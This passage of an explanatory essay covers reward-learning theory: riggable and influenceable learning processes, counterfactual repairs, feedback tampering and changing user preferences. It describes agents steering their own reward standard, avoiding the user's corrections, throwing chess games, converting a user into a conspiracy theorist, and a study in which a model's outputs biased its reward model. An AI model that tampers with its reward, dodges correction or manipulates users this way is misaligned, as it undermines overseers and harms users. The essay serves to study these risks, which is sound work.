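| The parents answer independently, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | 10 | 1 |

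If the parents always agree, the right answer exists before the child asks, and asking only reveals it. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable.

If the parents answer independently, the averages are the same, but the parents would give different answers half the time. In those cases the child's choice of parent decides its career, but the child can't predict which career it will get, so the process is unriggable but influenceable.

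A child who knows both answers in advance can ask the mother and collect 10. The process is then riggable and hardly counts as learning, because the child chooses its own standard. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a software version in which a bot is rewarded for admitting authorised users to a private forum and recognises them by a password. The bot could earn more reward by telling people the password.

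### The two definitions

Let $h$ be a complete history of actions and answers, $\mu$ a possible world (such as "the mother says banker, the father says doctor"), $\xi$ the agent's initial beliefs about which world it is in, and $\pi$ its strategy. The learning process $\rho(R \mid h)$ gives the probability of each standard $R$ after history $h$.

A process is uninfluenceable if the standard depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't change. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to the standards in each world, such that for every history

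$$\rho(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} \eta(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

Experience can then change the agent's beliefs about the world, and the standard follows from those beliefs.

No such rule exists when the parents answer independently. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of banking while this world is still possible, so the rule must assign banking to this world. A child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of medicine while the same world is still possible, so the rule must also assign medicine to it.

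A process is unriggable if no strategy can change the average standard. From any point $h'$ in the process, the expression

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h', \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} \rho(R \mid h)\, R$$

must be the same for every $\pi$. The inner sum is a weighted average of reward functions, which is itself a reward function. With independent parents, asking either one gives $(R_B + R_D)/2$, where $R_B$ is the banker standard and $R_D$ the doctor standard. If the child knows the answers, asking the mother gives $R_B$ and asking the father gives $R_D$.

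In a comment on Armstrong (2020), in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, the researcher Ryan Carey suggests comparing unriggable and uninfluenceable learning to drugs in medical trials. A drug that helps half the patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect but a large effect on individuals. Unriggable learning is like a drug with no average effect, while uninfluenceable learning is like one with no effect on any patient.

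### How the definitions are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable because of a principle that *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020), an informal introduction to the paper, calls conservation of expected evidence. Someone who thinks it 50% likely that both parents favour banking can't expect the answer to a question to raise that figure on average, because the possible increases and decreases, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out. In an uninfluenceable process, the probabilities of the standards are weighted averages of beliefs about the world, so no strategy can shift them on average either.

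The converse holds only in part. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart in which the agent sees the same things with the same probabilities and ends up with the same average standard after every history. The best strategy is therefore also the same, but the counterpart may need a different set of possible worlds.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) describes a ghost with a fixed opinion about the child's career. The ghost waits until the child approaches a parent, then possesses that parent and answers. If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, the child's experience is the same as with independent parents. But the answer now depends on a single fact, the ghost's opinion, which the child can't change.

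The paper's construction keeps the original four worlds but uses stranger standards. Where both parents say "banker", the standard is $1.5R_B - 0.5R_D$, and where only the mother does, it is $0.5R_B + 0.5R_D$. After the mother says "banker", these two worlds are equally likely, so their standards average to exactly $R_B$ (in numbers, 14.5 and 5.5 average to 10). The theorem therefore shows that the averages match, not that the original process was harmless.

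An unriggable but influenceable process is also fragile. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary and becomes 80% sure that she favours banking, while the chance that the father favours it is still 50%. Asking the mother is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, and asking the father 5.5, so the process has become riggable. Finding the ghost's diary would change both expected values equally.

### Reversing a standard without changing the average

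An unriggable process can go badly wrong even without new information. In another example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent's standard rewards a win for whichever side it gets. But before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two standards but not the sides.

The chance of ending up with the "white wins" standard is 50% with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, an agent playing white is rewarded when black wins, and losing on purpose is easy. Leaving draws aside, an agent as good as its opponent would expect a reward of 0.5 without the swap and nearly 1 with it. Someone who checked only how often each standard came up would find nothing wrong, even though the agent was trying to lose every game.

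### Accepting a loss under every standard

Riggable processes allow something odder. The agent in the paper maximises its reward under whichever standard it finally learns:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} \rho(R \mid h)\, R(h)$$

Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that the child now loses one point under both standards for asking the mother.

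| Choice | Reward under the banker standard | Reward under the doctor standard | Standard learned | Reward counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father scores one point higher whichever career is right. The child still asks the mother, because that scores 9 under the banker standard, while asking the father scores only 1 under the doctor standard. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

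They prove that the best strategy for an unriggable process never does this. They also prove that, for every riggable process, the candidate standards can be replaced so that the best strategy does do it, without changing how the process responds to answers. The replacement has to preserve weighted averages. One such replacement subtracts a point for asking the mother. The theorem doesn't imply that a given riggable evaluator already causes such losses with its present standards.

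In the lamp shop, a sacrifice might be a week of replies that both strict and lenient graders would mark down. If the resulting complaints made the judge lenient about everything afterwards, the policy could gain back more marks than it lost.

### The counterfactual repair

To stop steering, Armstrong and colleagues propose using the standard the agent would have learned if it had followed some fixed default strategy. In their example, an agent is told to maximise the reward written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what the envelope contained an hour ago, the agent can't change the reward. If it refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing in it.

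Any learning process can be converted this way. For a default strategy $\pi_0$, the new rule is

$$\eta(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, \rho(R \mid h)$$

This depends on the world and the default, but not on what the agent actually does, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

The researchers tested the repair on a small grid. The agent starts between money, worth 10 under the banker standard, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor standard. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. The father is one square away and the mother is two. An ordinary agent adopts the first answer it hears, and keeps an even mixture of the standards if it asks nobody. The repaired agent treats the mother's answer as correct because its default is to go straight to her.

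| Parents' answers | Repaired agent | Ordinary agent, by its own standard | Ordinary agent, by the mother's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor" | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Independent | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| Always the same | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother favours banking, the ordinary agent walks over to hear an answer it could already predict, while the repaired agent goes straight to the money. When both parents favour medicine, the ordinary agent avoids asking either. It takes the money and counts half its value, though under the correct standard it has earned nothing. When the parents are independent, it asks the father because he is closer, and half the time this gives it the wrong standard.

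The repaired agent's advantage comes partly from the choice of default. If the default had been to ask the father, a repaired agent would have pursued medicine in the first row, and that would have counted as success in the same comparison. The repair removes the agent's control over the standard, but somebody still has to choose a default that leads to a good standard.

### Feedback tampering

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use "feedback tampering" to mean an agent's influence on how people train or update its reward function. Armstrong and colleagues regard a process as riggable, roughly, if it gives the agent an incentive to tamper in this way.

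In Everitt and colleagues' main example, an agent should bring diamonds to a goal, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on tiles that change the values of rocks and diamonds. An ordinary agent uses the tiles to make both valuable and collects both. An agent that plans with its current reward function, and foresees how an update would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its reward function will never be updated, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it collects diamonds.

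Their other solutions include the counterfactual repair and direct learning, in which the agent treats corrections as evidence about what the user wants. A direct learner visits the user as soon as possible. But its designers have to specify how people's corrections relate to what those people want, and if they specify this incorrectly, the agent may dismiss good corrections.

The counterfactual repair can also discard good corrections, because an agent may ignore an update that the user wouldn't have made under the default. In the lamp shop, if the default were to leave the reply model switched off, nobody would have complained that a reply left out the safety warning, so the repaired judge would ignore one of its most useful stored complaints.

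Neither solution removes the agent's incentive to gather information. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. This still counts as uninfluenceable learning, as long as the user's answers are true.

### When people's preferences change

The career example assumes that the parents' opinions stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) allows an AI system to change what people want. In one example, the system loses 100 points when it first shows Bob conspiracy theories, because he dislikes them. They turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system then gains 100 points each time it shows him more. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, a system that plans at least three steps ahead scores higher by converting him.

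Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide which of a person's preferences should count. Counting the final preferences, which is closest to Armstrong and colleagues' agent, gives the system "carte blanche" to change them. Counting the initial ones can lock people in, so if Bob is a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the system, it would keep him one. Counting the preferences he would have developed without the system resembles the counterfactual repair. This gives the system no credit for improving on how his preferences would have developed, and it can still lead to harm. For example, a man who dreams of being a poet may hate the life after the system persuades him to become one.

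The researchers also propose allowing only actions that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as inaction. In several of their examples, this rule permits only inaction. They conclude that there may be no straightforward solution.

### Which evaluators fit the model

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the agent knows how its actions affect the standard, plans with that knowledge, and receives its reward according to the resulting standard. Most language models in training probably meet these assumptions only in part.

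Knowledge matters least, because trial and error can replace it, as it did when the agents on the grid learned to avoid questions. Planning is a bigger obstacle. *Reward function learning the learning process* points out that an agent with a general learning process must look at a whole episode to value a single action, which common step-by-step training methods don't do. The grid experiment avoided this problem by including the agent's current beliefs about the standard in the description of each situation.

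The period over which training counts scores also matters. If a judge grades each reply once and training uses only that grade, a reply that makes the judge more lenient later earns nothing extra. Training on total scores over a month would reward it. Short horizons don't prevent all influence, though. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately but loses trust later. Flattery can also earn a better rating immediately, as with GPT-4o.

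| Evaluator | Can the policy's work change the standard? | Can the policy gain from this? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | No | No |
| Reward model frozen before training | No | No, but the policy can still exploit its errors |
| Reward model refreshed in rounds | Yes, through the answers people compare | Yes, if training or selection rewards results in later rounds |
| Ratings from returning users | Yes, if replies change users' tastes | Yes, if the score covers long conversations or later visits |
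| Judge that stores lessons from its cases | Yes | Yes, if training rewards the total over many gradings |

The assumptions fit companies better than they fit most of the companies' AI models. A company can read how a judge updates its memory, submit work over several months and advertise only the final score.

A standard can also shift in a policy's favour without any planning. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a model so that, for prompts containing the words "can you", it gave either good answers that mentioned AI or poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by quality. In 41% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse happened in only 0.12%. When answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so the word itself didn't earn the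 higher rankings.

A reward model trained on these rankings nevertheless gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 77% of similar pairs. Training the original model against this reward model raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to 100%. The original model only had to produce answers in which mentioning AI correlated with quality, without predicting how those answers would affect the reward model.

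Hahm and colleagues built that connection deliberately, and the bias did not grow when they removed it. Some of the growth also did not come from a changed standard. Outside reward models had no bias towards the word, but selecting answers with them still increased its use, because this model's best answers contained it. The experiment shows that steering doesn't require intent, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary models have such connections.

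### A fixed standard can't be steered, but it can be wrong

A fixed standard is uninfluenceable because the rule $\eta$ assigns the same standard to every world, whatever the policy does. The lamp shop's ten-item list meets this definition but still rewards replies that state the old 14-day refund window.

The definition covers only which standard applies. A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a standard that permanently rewards human smiles. Nobody can rig it, but a powerful agent would have reason to give people drugs that make them smile.

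Learning can be proper in the technical sense and still reach the wrong answer. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that must find out whether people prefer cake or death by asking two guards, one of whom always lies. Asking a guard at random and accepting the answer is a proper learning process, though it gives the wrong standard half the time. Identifying the honest guard first and accepting only that guard's answer seems better, but this process can be manipulated. An AI that expects to hear "cake" and finds "death" easier to provide could put off the final question forever, or force the honest guard to say "death".

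Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a process while it runs, it "will almost certainly be riggable". To make it uninfluenceable, its designers have to settle many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". The lamp shop could prevent all steering by locking its list on the first day, but it could not then add the safety warning after the first electric shock.
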